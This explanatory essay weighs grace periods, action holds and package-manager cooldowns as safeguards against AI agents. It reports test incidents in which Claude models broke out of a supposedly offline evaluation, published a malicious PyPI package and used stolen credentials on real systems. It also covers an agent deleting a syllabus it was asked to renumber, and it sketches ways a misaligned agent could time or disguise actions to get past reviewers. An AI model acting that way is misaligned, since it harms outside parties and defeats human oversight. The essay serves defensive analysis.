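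An agent may have had nothing to do with the deletion of a Swedish reality TV show's edit. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and found that human error caused the deletion, with no AI involved. TV4 was better placed than most to find out, but it commissioned the show and isn't neutral. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that no reports explain what job the agent had on the server. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often agents delete things.

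A grace period would probably have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it. The deletion was a distinct event, and editors preparing a show for broadcast would soon notice that it was missing. If the server had hidden the files for 30 days before destroying them, somebody could have restored them. The grace period would not have helped if the deletion had bypassed it, for example by overwriting the files or wiping the whole disk.

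A hold with a notice would have been less reliable than a grace period, which works even if everyone involved was sure about the deletion at the time. Someone who deletes the wrong folder usually thinks it is the right one, and may let the countdown finish for the same reason.

TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup for the loss. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to repeat their work. A backup can stop working for months without anyone noticing, because nobody needs it until something else goes wrong. A soft delete leaves the original files in place, so there is no copying step to fail. The extra storage would cost little here. If the season filled ten terabytes, keeping it for another week would cost about $400 at the rate Railway's customer estimated.

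A hold might have been more useful in another recent case. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Renumbering pages shouldn't require deleting a document, so a notice showing the request next to the proposed deletion would have made the mistake obvious. A checking model could also have detected the mismatch.

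### When the operators think it is a simulation

In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, examines what went wrong.

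In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of the fictional company would install a certain package, a bundle of ready-made code. No such package existed on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name for the employee to install. It needed an email address to register, so it tried many email providers, looked for a phone number, and briefly tried to get money to pay for one. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter a security company's live database.

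Slowing the model would have made little difference. It took 1,881 actions, and the runs in these tests lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so it averaged at most about three actions a minute. It settled on its plan around action 70 and published the package around action 1,400. If the actions were evenly spaced, anyone watching would have had at least seven hours between the two to intervene.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the open connection until a review in July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started that review only because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. The report concludes that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

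A hold on the upload might have failed even with a reviewer, because a tester who believed everything was simulated would have seen "publish a package to PyPI" as a clever move in the exercise. The notice needed to include a fact that contradicted this belief, such as that the address was on the public internet. Network monitoring software can establish this without relying on what the model or the tester assumes.

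Anthropic's experiments suggest that telling the model the server was live on the public internet would have stopped it. Researchers replayed the run from chosen points with small changes. When they added hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this far more often but was no less likely to continue. When they added a line stating that the server was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the upload.

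Time alone did not lead the model to reconsider. Researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers shortly after committing to the plan, but in close to none by the time it published the package. When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. Asking an agent "Are you sure?" at the end of each delay would therefore provide little protection.

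A reminder of the rules worked much better, but only briefly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the message. A harness could use a hold to repeat the relevant rule immediately before releasing an action and let the model withdraw it. Because the model still continued in 10% of replays right after the reminder, a person or another system would still have to check the action.

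A program can do that check, but the result depends on what it reads. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Anthropic says its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably, though it developed them after the incidents.

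These incidents also included harm that a grace period could not have reversed. In four runs of another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model copied login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The company can change its passwords, but it can't be sure it has retrieved every copy of the data.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it withdrew that claim and found that the models had misread strong evidence and acted recklessly. Either way, closing the internet connection would have been a better safeguard than any delay. Anthropic believes closing it would have prevented all four incidents.

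### Waiting before installing new software

Ordinary developers could have avoided Claude's package by waiting a few days before installing new releases, because PyPI removed it after about an hour. Many package managers, the programs that download and install packages, can now enforce this wait by refusing any version less than a few days old. Developers call this a cooldown.

Cooldowns respond to a common attack in which a criminal steals the password of a popular package's maintainer and publishes a new version containing malicious code. Automated tools then install it in thousands of projects before anyone has examined it. Seth Larson, who works on security for Python, wants every package manager to have a cooldown so that people have time to respond to automated attacks (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*).

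People usually find malicious package versions quickly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives times for two attacks. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, were available for 2 hours 32 minutes. The first report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to block them. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times while they were available. The malicious versions of the second package, Telnyx, were available for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI suggests waiting three days, about 28 times as long as the LiteLLM attack lasted.

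GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a similar attack, in which malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen related packages were live for roughly two hours. Together, these packages have more than two billion downloads a week. GitHub also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which a cooldown could have blocked most of the short-lived malicious versions.

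A few attacks last a week or more. William Woodruff, an advocate of cooldowns, examined ten attacks, and eight had a window of less than a week. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) quotes his estimate that a cooldown would reduce exposure by 80% to 90%. That is probably too optimistic, because lists like his include only discovered attacks. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports on eight malicious JavaScript packages, some of which public security warnings did not cover.

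Very short cooldowns may miss even attacks that people find quickly. According to Nesbitt, Microsoft's code editor VS Code waits two hours before automatically updating extensions. If the LiteLLM attack had involved an extension, that wait would have ended about half an hour too early.

Cooldowns have spread quickly, mostly because tools have started to include them. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses, gained an optional cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects adopted one in the next ten months, most often of seven days. Dependabot then made a three-day wait the default in August 2026, according to *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026). In October, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026) reported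 that the programming language Rust would add an optional cooldown.

The main drawback is that a delay can also hold back a security fix, which leaves the flaw open to attack for longer. Dependabot therefore skips the cooldown for security updates. Hex, a package manager for the language Elixir, lifts its cooldown if the version a project already uses has a known flaw. Readers of Brockmeier's article saw a weakness in such exceptions, since an attacker who can mark a release as urgent can skip the wait.

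A developer can also bypass a cooldown by accident. Paterson notes that the project's settings might not apply to an installation command run outside the project's folder. An agent that installs packages as it works could easily run such a command, so the setting should apply to the whole machine, as PyPI recommends. The company should also test the setting, because in one attack that Nesbitt mentions, an old version of a package manager did not apply the cooldown.

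### Who finds the attack if everybody waits?

Paterson's main objection is that cooldowns depend on other people getting hacked first. Developers who don't wait install the malicious version, discover the damage and report it, which protects those who wait. If every developer waited seven days, an attack might go unnoticed for seven days and then reach them all at once.

Woodruff replies that security companies find most of the problems and have a financial reason to examine new packages as quickly as possible. He also doubts that everyone will ever wait.

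The evidence partly supports both. PyPI automatically removed Claude's package, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies scanning new releases. In the Telnyx attack, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block. Both packages would have been caught even if every ordinary developer had waited to install them.

The LiteLLM attack supports Paterson's argument better. According to the security company Trend Micro, people discovered the attack because a bug in the malicious code crashed a computer. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users. If everyone had waited to install the release, they might have discovered the attack later, unless a scanner had found the code first.

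Paterson proposes that the site hosting the packages hold each new version before releasing it. During the wait, scanners would examine it and volunteers could test it. The package's maintainers would also get a notice, so if a criminal had used one of their passwords to publish it, they would find out before it reached the public. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agrees that having the site hold new versions would be better, but thinks developers have become too used to instant publication to give it up.

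The objection is therefore a good reason to pay for scanning and to move the wait to the hosting site, but it gives companies little reason to avoid cooldowns now. Willison (2026) calls cooldowns probably the best current defence, but acknowledges that they rely on somebody else to spot the attack.

Outsiders rarely catch the problem while an agent's action is on hold. Code that steals passwords harms everyone who installs it, so a stranger can recognise it and warn them all. A wrong price in an email is a mistake only for the company that sent it. No outside firm is looking for it, so the company has to provide its own reviewer or checking program.

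### Agents that anticipate the delay

Unlike an agent that makes an honest mistake, a hijacked agent might plan around a delay, and so might a misaligned one, meaning an agent that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such an agent could announce a harmful action when the reviewer is likely to be asleep, describe it as routine, or hide it among many harmless requests. It could also choose a kind of harm that the delay doesn't cover.

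Attackers who target software can already wait out a delay. GitHub warns that a cooldown, which postpones updates to newly released versions, does little against malicious code that stays inactive until long after its release. Sometimes attackers may not have to wait. For one type of package, Dependabot measures age from the date the developer wrote the code, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown.

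A company can make a hold harder to plan around by giving the agent no control over it. The harness should start the clock when it receives the call and write the notice from the call, not from the agent's description. The harness can count only working hours, just as the limit on UK bank holds counts only business days. If an agent announces 50 actions at once, the harness can stop the clock until somebody has reviewed them.

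Even with these measures, a hold treats silence as consent, so an agent that can wait indefinitely for a distracted reviewer will eventually find one. Actions that could do serious, permanent harm therefore need explicit approval if there is any reason to suspect the agent.

The delay still has some value. It forces the agent to commit to an exact action, in a record it can't edit, before the action takes effect. A checking program can examine that record at any hour. An attacker who hijacks an agent with instructions on a web page also may not know how long the company's holds last or who reviews them, unless the company uses a published default.

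There is little evidence so far that agents do this on their own. In the four test incidents, Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence or evade oversight. However, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when researchers told it that nobody operating the test would read the answer. Anthropic describes the effect as small, but it suggests that what an agent writes can depend on who it expects to read it, which is another reason not to let it write the notice.

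### Attackers without delays

Criminals have no reason to slow their own agents. Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had stopped what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further attempts to misuse Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An attacker can also run a freely available model in a harness with no limits, so a rule requiring delays in harnesses will mostly restrain people who follow rules.

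Delays still work only in systems the attacker wants to use, such as a bank's hold on suspicious payments, a hosting company's recovery window or a package manager's cooldown. They don't help once the attacker has copied the data, so a company that expects data theft should spend more on keeping intruders out than on slowing its own agents.
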